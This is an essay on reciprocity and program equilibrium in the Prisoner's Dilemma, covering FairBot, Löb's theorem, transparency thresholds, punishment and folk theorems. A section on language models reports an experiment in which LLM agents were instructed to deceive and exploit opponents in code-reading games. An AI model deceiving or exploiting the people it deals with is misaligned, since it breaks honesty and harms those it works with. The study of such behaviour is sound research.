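Rabin's theory and López-Pérez's model also differ on mutual defection. In Rabin's theory, two defectors have each been unkind and may want to hurt each other. In López-Pérez's model, only those who kept the norm feel anger, so neither defector is angry. The defectors in Falk and colleagues' Zurich experiment often did punish each other when punishment cost little, which seems to support Rabin's theory. But they punished cooperators almost as often, so a large part of this punishment probably had little to do with reciprocity.

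It is also unclear whether people reward good intentions. López-Pérez cites an experiment by Dufwenberg and Gneezy in which one player could take a sum of money or leave a second player to divide a different sum between them. How much the second player gave back did not depend on how much the first had passed up, although it should have if people were repaying kindness. Other experiments have found the opposite. López-Pérez accepts that intentions matter, and defends leaving them out mainly because this makes his model much easier to use. He also concedes that his norm is eccentric in permitting any response at all once someone has broken it.

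### When players can read intentions

In an ordinary game, Ann has to guess Ben's intentions and may be wrong. In a transparent game, she may be able to read them from his program or his character. But he can also read hers, and he may find that she is cooperating only because it benefits her.

A self-interested Ann cooperates if she can see that Ben will copy her move. On Rabin's measure, her cooperation is not kind. Given Ben's policy, defecting would leave both of them with 0 instead of 2, so it is wasteful and doesn't count towards the midpoint. The midpoint is therefore 2, which is what she gives him, so her kindness is zero. If Ben copies only to repay kindness, he has nothing to repay and will defect, which contradicts the assumption that he copies her move.

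*Rotten Kids with Bad Intentions* (Netzer and Schmutzler, 2010) proves a general version of this result. Suppose one of two players cares only about her own payoff and the other cares about reciprocity. If the measure of kindness excludes wasteful moves, as Rabin's does, neither player is ever kind in equilibrium. For example, an employer who cares only about profit may pay a higher wage, but because the worker knows her motive, the raise makes him less resentful without making him grateful.

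Isoni and Sugden (2018) describe a similar problem in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*. Rabin's kind of reciprocity cannot explain trust that benefits both sides, even though repaying kindness seems a natural explanation for trust. They propose instead that people are willing to play their part in a mutually beneficial practice as long as others play theirs. On this view, Ben can return Ann's cooperation without first deciding that she did him a favour.

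Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid the problem by defining a move as wasteful only if some alternative is at least as good for both players whatever the other player does, and better for at least one of them in at least one case. Defecting is not wasteful under this definition, because it would give Ann 3 if Ben always cooperated. It therefore counts towards the midpoint, which falls to 1, so Ann's kindness rises from zero to 1. In López-Pérez's theory, her motive makes no difference because she has kept the norm.

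These theories can differ on whether Ben owes Ann anything, even given the same facts about what she did, what she expected and why she did it. Rabin assumes for simplicity that both players use the same standard of fairness, but two players who can read each other perfectly may still hold different ones.

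## Programs that defect unless they can verify cooperation

Ann and Ben can play a program game, in which programs that read each other's code choose their moves, so they don't need to judge each other's kindness. The simplest programs ignore what they read. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot. As in the ordinary game, two DefectBots are in equilibrium and two CooperateBots are not, so mutual defection remains possible even when the programs can read each other's code. To make cooperation stable, a program has to respond to what it reads.

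### Cooperating only with exact copies

Preston McAfee described the first such program in 1984. J. V. Howard described it in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later did too. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to CliqueBot's code: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If Ann and Ben both submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets 0 at best, so he has no reason to switch.

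The weakness of this program is that it compares texts. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, which has no effect on what the program does, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Ann and Ben would then get 0 each, although both had intended to cooperate. Ann could give her program a list of other acceptable programs, but it would still defect against any program she had not thought to include.

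### Cooperating on proof

A better test would depend on what Ben's program does, however he wrote it. Ann's program could run Ben's and copy the result. But if Ben's program works the same way, each will run the other forever. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by making the program look for a proof.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with FairBot: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
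```

The proof has to start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so these axioms can be used to prove things about programs.

FairBot is unexploitable, which means that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only if there is a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and if the axioms are sound, anything they prove is true. Ann therefore never gets −1 with FairBot, and the most Ben can get against it is 2, by submitting a program that provably cooperates.

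Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This result is harder to see, because each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to work out the outcome without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first. The two programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

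Let *P* be any statement. Löb's theorem is that if the axioms prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", they also prove *P*. This is surprising because the conditional sounds harmless even when *P* is false. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the axioms proved that the hypothesis is true if provable, they would also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false.

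The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P* is true". Suppose the axioms prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.

1. If *L* is provable, then so is "if *L* is provable, then *P* is true", because the two are equivalent.
2. If *L* is provable, then it is also provable that *L* is provable, since one can check the proof. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of *P*.
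3. So if *L* is provable, *P* is provable, and therefore true by our supposition.
4. Step 3 establishes that if *L* is provable, then *P* is true. But that is equivalent to *L*, so we have now proved *L*.
5. Since *L* is provable, *P* is true by step 3.

Every step can be carried out within the axioms, so they prove *P*.

Let *A* be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Ben's, and let *B* be the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ann's. The two programs can have different text.

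1. If *B* is provable, Ann's program cooperates, so *A* is true. If *A* is provable, Ben's program cooperates, so *B* is true. Both facts follow from the code.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*. By step 1, both would then be true.
3. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true. The axioms can prove this conditional, because it rests only on the code and on elementary logic.
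4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "*A* and *B*".
5. There is therefore a proof that each program cooperates, and so both do.

A similar argument does not show that both programs defect. FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and a proof that its opponent defects has no effect on its decision. A proof of mutual defection would therefore not cause the programs to defect.

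FairBot cannot be run as defined, because no computer can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch limits the search to proofs of fewer than *k* characters. Later papers call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation". If *k* is too small for any proof, two DUPOCs defect against each other. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that they cooperate once *k* is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this result by computer in their own proof system. They proved what the programs would do, because running the search would be impractical.

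### What to do without a proof

A programmer might prefer to cooperate by default and defect only on evidence of defection. CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", does this.

```
CUPOD(opponent):
    if there is a proof under k characters that opponent defects against CUPOD: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in 2026 by noticing that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code turns it into the other program. The proof system treats the two moves symmetrically, so the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. Swapping the moves throughout a match between DUPOC and CUPOD therefore gives the same match with the players' places exchanged, which means the two programs must make opposite moves.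 DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

If Ann submits DUPOC and Ben submits CUPOD, she gets 3 and he gets −1, whatever the value of *k*. Neither program finds the proof it is looking for, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates by default. CUPOD also does badly against a copy of itself, because both copies defect when *k* is large. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with the moves swapped. Duclaux and colleagues proved the result about DUPOC and CUPOD only for their own proof system, and their proof depends on that system's symmetry.

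They also corrected a claim by Critch, Dennis and Russell, who had stated that a program would cooperate with CooperateBot if it defects whenever it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The program actually defects against every opponent once *k* is large enough, just as DefectBot does, even though its condition for defecting seems reasonable. If it finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the conditional is true, whatever the opponent does. The conditional is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so the program defects.

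### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it.

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
       and a proof that opponent defects against DefectBot: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
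```

CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and gets 3. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and like FairBot, it cannot be exploited. Its defection against CooperateBot is not retaliation, because CooperateBot never defects. Ann had no reason to cooperate, because Ben submitted a program that would cooperate whatever hers did.

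The second proof is allowed to use an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that the axioms are consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot and FairBot would not cooperate with each other.

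This makes it difficult to build a PrudentBot with a limited search. Duclaux and colleagues studied a version that looks for both proofs under the same limit *k*. To cooperate with DUPOC or with its own copy, it must find a short proof that another search of the same length fails. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If one does, the programs cooperate in both matches; otherwise they defect in both.

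### Running the opponent's program

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld introduced the ε-grounded Fair Bot, a program that uses simulation without an endless regress. Oesterheld (2022) describes it in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Here, *e* stands for the small probability ε in the program's name.

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability e: cooperate
    otherwise: run opponent against GroundedFairBot and make the same move
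```

When two of these programs meet, Ann's may run Ben's, which may run Ann's, and so on. But each run has a probability *e* of cooperating immediately, so the chain eventually ends. The earlier programs in the chain then copy that cooperation, and both players get 2. The average number of nested runs is (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 9 if *e* is 0.1.

To see whether Ben could do better, let *p* be the probability that his program cooperates against Ann's GroundedFairBot. Ann's program cooperates outright with probability *e* and otherwise copies a run of Ben's, so it cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. Ben gains 3 when Ann's program cooperates and loses 1 when his own does. His expected payoff is therefore

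3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] − *p* = 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*p*.

If *e* is less than 2/3, this rises with *p*, so Ben does best to submit a program that is certain to cooperate, and gets 2. At exactly 2/3 he gets 2 whatever he does. If *e* is greater than 2/3, he does better to defect. Two GroundedFairBots are therefore in program equilibrium as long as *e* is above zero and at most 2/3.

Unlike FairBot, this program can be exploited a little. Against DefectBot it cooperates with probability *e*, so Ann expects to get −*e* and Ben expects 3*e*. With *e* at 0.1, a defector gets 0.3 on average instead of 2. Reducing *e* to 0.01 cuts Ann's expected loss to 0.01 but raises the average number of nested runs to 99.

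Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, argue that simulation is more practical than proof. If Ben's program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output, but Ann's program can still run it.

Simulation is harder with three players. Each program would have to run two others, so an average run would start 2(1 − *e*) new ones. If *e* is below one half, the number of runs can grow without limit. A program could instead run one opponent chosen at random, but that may not reveal who deserves punishment. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the first player can punish either of the other two. If her program runs the second player's program and it defects, that defection may be unprovoked or a response to a defection by the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs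 the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the number of levels of simulation. Each program can then run all the others and still finish.

### Which programs cooperate with one another

The table shows how the programs fare against four opponents, listing the move of the program on the left first. C stands for cooperate and D for defect. The table also includes CIMCIC, a variant of DUPOC by Critch, Dennis and Russell, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The entries assume that searches are long enough, and those for PrudentBot assume unlimited searches.

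| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Its own copy | DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | D, D |
| DUPOC | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| CIMCIC | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| CUPOD | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, D |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| GroundedFairBot | C, C | D, D (C, D with probability *e*) | C, C | C, C |

Oesterheld proves that DUPOC, CIMCIC, GroundedFairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another, and that any two of them form a program equilibrium. Ann and Ben can therefore cooperate even if they choose quite different methods. For example, DUPOC cooperates with GroundedFairBot if it is provable that GroundedFairBot cooperates. If DUPOC cooperates, GroundedFairBot does too, either outright or by copying DUPOC. So if it is provable that GroundedFairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore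 provable that GroundedFairBot cooperates, and so both programs cooperate.

PrudentBot has to be modified because GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability *e*. The original PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that are certain to defect against DefectBot, so it would defect against GroundedFairBot. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − *e*.

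CliqueBot is incompatible with all the others. When it meets DUPOC, both defect, although DUPOC would have cooperated with a program that provably cooperated. Ann loses 2 by using CliqueBot here because it fails to recognise a program that would reciprocate, not because it is punishing Ben for anything he did.

These programs respond to a defector only by withholding cooperation. None of them sacrifices any of Ann's payoff to reduce Ben's further. With these payoffs, losing Ann's cooperation is enough to deter Ben from defecting. Other games may require harsher responses, which Tennenholtz's general theorem about program games allows.

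### Language models as players

Until recently, people wrote these programs by hand and studied them mainly through proofs. Large language models can now read and write the code, which makes experiments possible. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested how well models understand such programs. The models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, and had to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

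OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 percent correct. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, it still got 84.2 percent, so it was not relying on names such as "Tit for Tat". Reasoning step by step greatly helped the weaker models. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2 to 79.7 percent on the original code. All the models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

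This test is easier than the one FairBot has to pass. CooperateBot and a strategy that retaliates against every defection both cooperate throughout with an unconditional cooperator, so a model can classify both correctly without distinguishing between them. The models also did not have to predict how a strategy would respond to a program that was reading it. An error rate of one in eight would matter more in a real game, where a wrong prediction of cooperation could leave Ann with −1.

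In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code. The programs played ten rounds of either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and can harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The agents then saw the results and each other's programs, and wrote new ones. They did this ten times in each of ten independent runs. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

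The agents told to cooperate mostly wrote defences against exploitation, according to another model, GPT-4o, which classified the programs. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do much better than them. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

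These results don't show that language models achieve the kind of cooperation FairBot does. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents came to rely on simple strategies that respond to the opponent's earlier moves, which can sustain cooperation over many rounds even if the players can't read each other's code. A test of FairBot's kind of cooperation would need a one-round game, where a program can base its choice only on the other's code.

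Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read one player's program and write the best reply to it. They ran the reply, gave the model any error messages and the resulting scores, and let it revise the program. They alternated between the two players and kept the pair of programs with the highest combined score. In three simple games, the players quickly reached the best outcome. In one, each player gets 11 for the right pair of actions and −30 for certain mismatches, and the programs immediately reached the maximum total of 22. In a harder task, where two players have to collect food together on a grid, performance was unstable and fell towards the end.

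In all of these tasks the players' interests coincided, so neither could gain by defecting and neither had anything to retaliate against. The model read the opponent's program beforehand and wrote a reply to that program, but the two programs did not read each other during play. If the opponent then switched programs, the reply could not detect the change by reading the new code, whereas FairBot and the other conditional programs examine whatever program they meet.

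## When the prospect of retaliation keeps cooperation stable

FairBot can keep Ben cooperating because it examines his whole program before it moves. People and firms usually know much less about one another, and some of what they think they know is wrong. Whether Ben still has a reason to cooperate then depends on whether Ann would notice a defection, what she could do about it, and how often she would accuse him by mistake. A threat strong enough to hold people to a good arrangement can also hold them to a terrible one.

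### Defections that leave no trace

Suppose Ben can replace his program with one that looks the same to Ann's program but defects. Her program receives the same information, so it makes the same move. If that move was to cooperate, Ben gets 3 instead of 2.

Duclaux and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program he submits and any information it receives about its opponent, he could switch to a program that makes any move he likes and looks the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. The theorem covers players who each submit one definite program rather than choosing one at random.

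To prove this, suppose that Ann's and Ben's programs are in program equilibrium. Ben could submit a program that looks like his old one but makes a best reply to the move Ann's program makes. Ann's program would still make the same move, so Ben would get the highest possible payoff against that move. But in equilibrium no new program can raise his payoff, so his old program must already have been making a best reply. The same is true of Ann, so their moves form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, if two moves form a Nash equilibrium, two programs that make those moves whatever they read are in program equilibrium.

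In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium outcome, even if only one player can cheat unobserved. If Ben can, he defects in every equilibrium. Ann would then get −1 by cooperating and could get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so she defects too.

Ann may therefore learn a good deal about Ben without either of them benefiting. If she learns only which programming language he uses, he can still write a program in that language that defects. If she tests his program in a fixed set of trial games, he can make it cooperate in those and defect in all others. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, tests can deter him only if his program cannot distinguish the real game from a test.

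They studied the cases between no information and full information by running computations with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, and the same payoffs as Ann and Ben's. Each program received a blurred signal about its opponent, which gave a probability for each of the eight candidates. It cooperated if the candidates it was willing to cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, so a higher α makes a program more cautious. They measured transparency, *t*, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. They raised *t* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and computed the equilibria at each step.

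Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency (*t*) increased. With α at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when *t* was 0.47, but there was a fully cooperative equilibrium at 0.48 and at every higher level. More cautious programs, those with a higher α, needed more transparency. With α at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on how similarly the programs behave and 0.07 for signals based on how similar their code is. With α at 1, cooperation required complete transparency, because any doubt made the programs defect.

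The change is abrupt partly because the programs are designed to compare a probability with a fixed cutoff, so their moves switch all at once. The figures also depend on which programs are used and on the unsolved problem about proof lengths that affects PrudentBot. If the short proofs exist, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always helps. A more informative signal makes cheating easier to notice, but it also changes what the programs respond to.

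### How much a defector can lose

If Ann does notice that Ben has switched programs, the most she can do is hold him to his punishment floor, the lowest payoff that others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the floor is 0, because if Ann defects, Ben's best reply is to defect too.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proved that the floor determines which outcomes can be stable when programs read each other. A set of payoffs can arise in program equilibrium if and only if some combination of strategies produces it and no player gets less than their floor. Both players submit the same text:

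```
AgreementBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to AgreementBot's code:
        make the move agreed for this player
    otherwise: make the move that holds opponent to the punishment floor
```

A player who submits anything else gets at most the floor, so nobody gains by switching. No equilibrium can give Ann less than 0, because she could always submit DefectBot. With more than two players, the text also has to specify how the others will treat each player who might deviate. Economists call results like this folk theorems because game theorists knew the original theorem about repeated games long before anyone published it.

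The theorem covers many outcomes besides mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Ann and Ben could agree that she will always cooperate and he will cooperate half the time, which gives her 0.5 and him 2.5. The size of the temptation makes no difference. Even if Ben could get 300 by defecting against a cooperator, he couldn't collect it, because Ann's program would detect the change in his program's text and defect.

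Adding the second stage lets either player give up 1 to take 3 from the other. Ben can defect and then punish Ann whatever she does. Her best reply is to defect and not punish him, which leaves her with 0 − 3, so the payoff she can guarantee herself falls from 0 to −3. If both players submit programs that cooperate and threaten this punishment, each still gets 2, because neither program carries out the threat.

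But mutual cooperation was already stable when the floor was 0. The lower floor only adds worse outcomes. A threat can now support extortion, with an equilibrium in which Ann cooperates and gets −1 while Ben defects and gets 3. Both players can also defect and then punish each other three quarters of the time, which gives each −3. *Hell is game theory folk theorems*, a blog post by jessicata, argues that punishment in general adds bad equilibria without adding good ones.

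Withholding cooperation is enough to deter defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in a three-player game from Cooper and colleagues. Ben and Cleo can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Ann can do nothing or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If Ben and Cleo both cooperate and Ann does nothing, each player gets 6. If Ben alone defects, he gets 11. Cleo can respond by defecting, but Ben still gets 8, which is more than 6. If Ann also takes 3 from him, he gets 5. Universal cooperation therefore depends on Ann's power to take something from Ben.

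Even this threat deters players only from defecting alone. If Ben and Cleo both defect, they have 16 between them instead of 12, and Ann can only move 3 from one to the other. If she picks her victim at random, each expects 8. Program equilibrium, like Nash equilibrium, requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so it doesn't rule out joint defections like this one.

A punishment that is never carried out causes no losses, but nobody observes it either. Ben can find the threat in the text of Ann's program, whereas someone dealing with an ordinary person may have to guess whether the threat is real. Spiegler (2005), in *Testing threats in repeated games*, proposes an equilibrium concept in which players may justify their beliefs only by what happens in equilibrium. A player who gives up a short-term gain because of a threat must test that threat. Under this standard, deterrence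 includes occasional provocations, so the punishment does cause losses.

### How often players misread one another

Mistakes also lead to punishment that the players would rather avoid. Suppose Ben reads Ann's choice correctly with probability *p* and copies the move he thinks she is making. Ann's expected payoffs are 3*p* − 1 for cooperating and 3(1 − *p*) for defecting, the same as with a partner who thinks like her and matches her move with probability *p*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when *p* is at least 2/3.

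Now suppose that Ben also gives up 1 to take 3 from Ann whenever he reads her as a defector. If she cooperates, there is a 1 − *p* chance that he misreads her and she loses 3, so she expects 3*p* − 1 − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 4. If she defects, she expects 3(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 3 − 6*p*. Cooperating is now at least as good as defecting when *p* is at least 7/12, or about 58 percent, so a harsher response can make up for less accurate reading.

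| Ann's expected payoff | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben only withholds: Ann cooperates | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Ben only withholds: Ann defects | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ben also punishes: Ann cooperates | −0.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Ben also punishes: Ann defects | −0.6 | −2.4 | −3 |

At 90 percent accuracy, withholding is enough to make Ann cooperate. Adding the punishment lowers her payoff from 1.7 to 1.4, because Ben sometimes punishes her even though she cooperates. It also lowers his from 2.1 to 2, because punishing her reduces his own payoff. Whenever *p* is above 2/3 but below 1, both would be better off if he stopped punishing.

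Punishment changes Ann's choice only when *p* is between 7/12 and 2/3. But in this range her expected payoff from cooperating, 6*p* − 4, is negative, so she does worse than the 0 she would get if both defected. At 60 percent accuracy, the threat makes her switch from defecting to cooperating, which lowers her expected payoff from 1.2 to −0.4 and raises Ben's from −0.4 to 2. Ben gains more than Ann loses, so their combined payoff doubles from 0.8 to 1.6.

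Ann would do better under a smaller penalty. If Ben took only 1 from apparent defectors, the accuracy threshold would be 62.5 percent, and at that accuracy Ann would expect 0.5 from cooperating. A penalty of 30 would lower the threshold to about 52 percent, but Ann would then expect −1.3 from cooperating even if Ben were right 90 percent of the time. Ben must be right more than half the time whatever the size of the penalty, because otherwise he would punish cooperators at least as often as defectors.

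### How many others are willing to cooperate

So far, Ann has known Ben's policy and doubted only his accuracy. When she deals with strangers, she must also consider how many of them would return her cooperation. Gauthier included this in his case for constrained maximization. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in a population where everyone else is a straight maximizer. Let *s* be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and *m* the probability that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straight maximizer for a constrained one and cooperates with him. In all other cases, both defect.

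With Ann and Ben's payoffs, a constrained maximizer gets 2 from each successful recognition and loses 1 each time someone fools her, so she expects 2*rs* − (1 − *r*)*m*. A straight maximizer gets 3 each time he fools someone, so he expects 3*rm*. The constrained maximizer does better if

*s*/*m* > 1 + 1/(2*r*).

If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as they fall for an impostor. If they are a tenth of the population, the ratio must be above 6, and if they are a hundredth, above 51. A small group therefore needs to be very good at telling its members from outsiders. If constrained maximizers recognise each other 80 percent of the time and fall for impostors 20 percent of the time, the disposition is advantageous only when more than a sixth of the population shares it, so a smaller group might never become established even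 though a larger one would prosper.

Capraro and Halpern's condition for translucent players is less favourable to a minority of cooperators. If fewer than a third of people cooperate, Ann should defect even if others would certainly detect it. This is because a translucent player has to accept the loss from cooperating before she knows what sort of person she has met, whereas constrained maximizers can withhold cooperation from the straight maximizers they recognise. If constrained maximizers never make a mistake, *m* is zero and they benefit from their disposition however rare it is.

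### When the players will meet again

Most retaliation between people relies on memory, since they cannot read each other's plans. Suppose Ann and Ben play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and can see each other's past moves. The discount factor δ is how much a unit of payoff in the next round is worth now, though it can also stand for the probability that there will be another round.

Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever. Continued cooperation is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore stable if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. An accurate reader would have defected before the defector could get the 3, but here he gets it, so later retaliation has to outweigh this gain.

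The threat of permanent defection is credible because once Ben expects Ann to defect forever, he would only lose by cooperating, and the same is true for her. The economist James Friedman showed more generally that if an outcome is better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium of the single round, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium.

Costly punishment is harder to make credible because Ann would rather not carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that repetition can give her a reason to do so. In their two-player equilibrium, after a deviation each player spends a fixed number of rounds using the strategy that most limits what the other can earn, and the punishment restarts if either player departs from it.

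Here is a simple version with Ann and Ben's payoffs. If either defects when they should be cooperating, then in the next round both defect and each gives up 1 to take 3 from the other, so each gets −4. They return to cooperating once both have carried out the punishment, and repeat the punishment round if either fails to. Ben gains 1 by defecting but then gets −4 instead of 2 in the next round, so he has no incentive to defect if 6δ is at least 1. Similarly, Ann saves 1 by not punishing when she should, but then gets −4 instead of 2 in the next round. Both will therefore keep to the rule if δ is at least 1/6. If the punishment were permanent defection instead, δ would have to be at least 1/3.

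In this game, Ann's self-interested reason to punish depends entirely on future rounds. If both players know which round is the last, she has no reason to punish in it. By backward induction, they then have no reason to cooperate or punish in any earlier round either. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that cooperation can survive in long games with a fixed end if there is a small chance that a player is irrational in a suitable way, because self-interested players can then gain by acting as if they were irrational too. Different kinds of irrationality support different outcomes, and nearly every outcome that endless repetition can support can be supported by one of them.

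Programs can recreate the effect of repetition in a single game. Kovarik (2024) analyses agents who watch a joint simulation of their own situation before they act. The simulated agents have watched a simulation too, and so on, with a small chance at each level that the chain ends. This is strategically equivalent to repeating the game forever, so the folk theorems for repeated games apply. The equivalence also explains why GroundedFairBot is in equilibrium with its copy only if it cooperates without simulating with a probability of at most 2/3. The chance of another simulation is then at least 1/3, which is the minimum δ for permanent retaliation.

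### Threats that support terrible outcomes

The folk theorems show which outcomes retaliation can support, but those outcomes need not benefit anyone. In *Hell is game theory folk theorems*, jessicata imagines 100 prisoners who each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. Every ten seconds, the temperature in degrees Celsius becomes the average of the dials. The prisoners cannot die, and each wants only to be cooler. In a single round, each would do best to choose 30, whatever the others chose.

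Suppose instead that every prisoner chooses 99, but switches to 100 if anyone went below the required setting in the last round. If one prisoner turns her dial down to 30, the temperature drops to 98.31. In the next round, everyone chooses 100. She gains 0.69 of a degree in the first round and loses a whole degree in the second. If she stays at 30 forever, the others stay at 100, and the temperature is 99.3. Each prisoner is therefore better off staying at 99 as long as the others follow the rule. The punishment floor corresponds to 99.3 degrees, so retaliation can support any temperature below that.

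This can happen in a single round if the prisoners submit programs. They could all submit a program that sets the dial to 99 if all the programs match and to 100 otherwise. A lone dissenter would again get 99.3 degrees at best.

Many readers of the post could not see why anyone would punish a person for making the room cooler. *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, a follow-up on the same forum, presents a version in which the punishment lasts forever, and a commenter there correctly objects that the threat is not credible. If everyone else will choose 100 whatever happens, each punisher can make the room 0.7 of a degree cooler by choosing 30, without further penalty. The objection does not apply to jessicata's version, where the punishment ends after one round if everyone takes part. A prisoner who refuses to punish gains 0.7 of a degree now but brings on another round at 100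 instead of 99. If δ is at least 0.7, she does at least as well by punishing. The equilibrium, which every prisoner hates, is therefore subgame-perfect if the prisoners are patient enough.

A more damaging reply is that two rebels are enough to bring the temperature below 99. If two prisoners keep their dials at 30 and the other 98 choose 100, the temperature is 98.6. One of them could start alone and wait for another to join. The hell at 99 degrees therefore fails a stricter standard that some game theorists use, strong Nash equilibrium, which requires that no group could gain by changing strategy together.

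*Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, another reply on the forum, points out a related weakness. One stubborn rebel already brings the maximum penalty, so the others have nothing more to lose by joining her. The reply repairs this by lowering the required setting to 89 and raising it by one degree for each rebel in the previous round. The penalty then reaches its maximum only when there are eleven rebels, and until that point each additional rebel makes things worse for herself. A slightly less terrible outcome can therefore be much harder to escape, since a group that permanently chose 30 would need sixteen members to get the temperature below 89.

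Other readers doubted that the example predicts anything, since retaliation could support 31 degrees just as well as 99. The follow-up describes the folk theorems as neutral because they show that many equilibria exist but not which will occur. One commenter simulated agents that could choose 30, choose 100, follow the hellish rule or pick at random. The agents tended to switch to whatever had brought better results, and in all ten runs they all ended up choosing 30. Because they started with a random mixture of strategies, the simulation suggests that such agents are unlikely to fall into this hell, but not that they could escape it if they were all already there.

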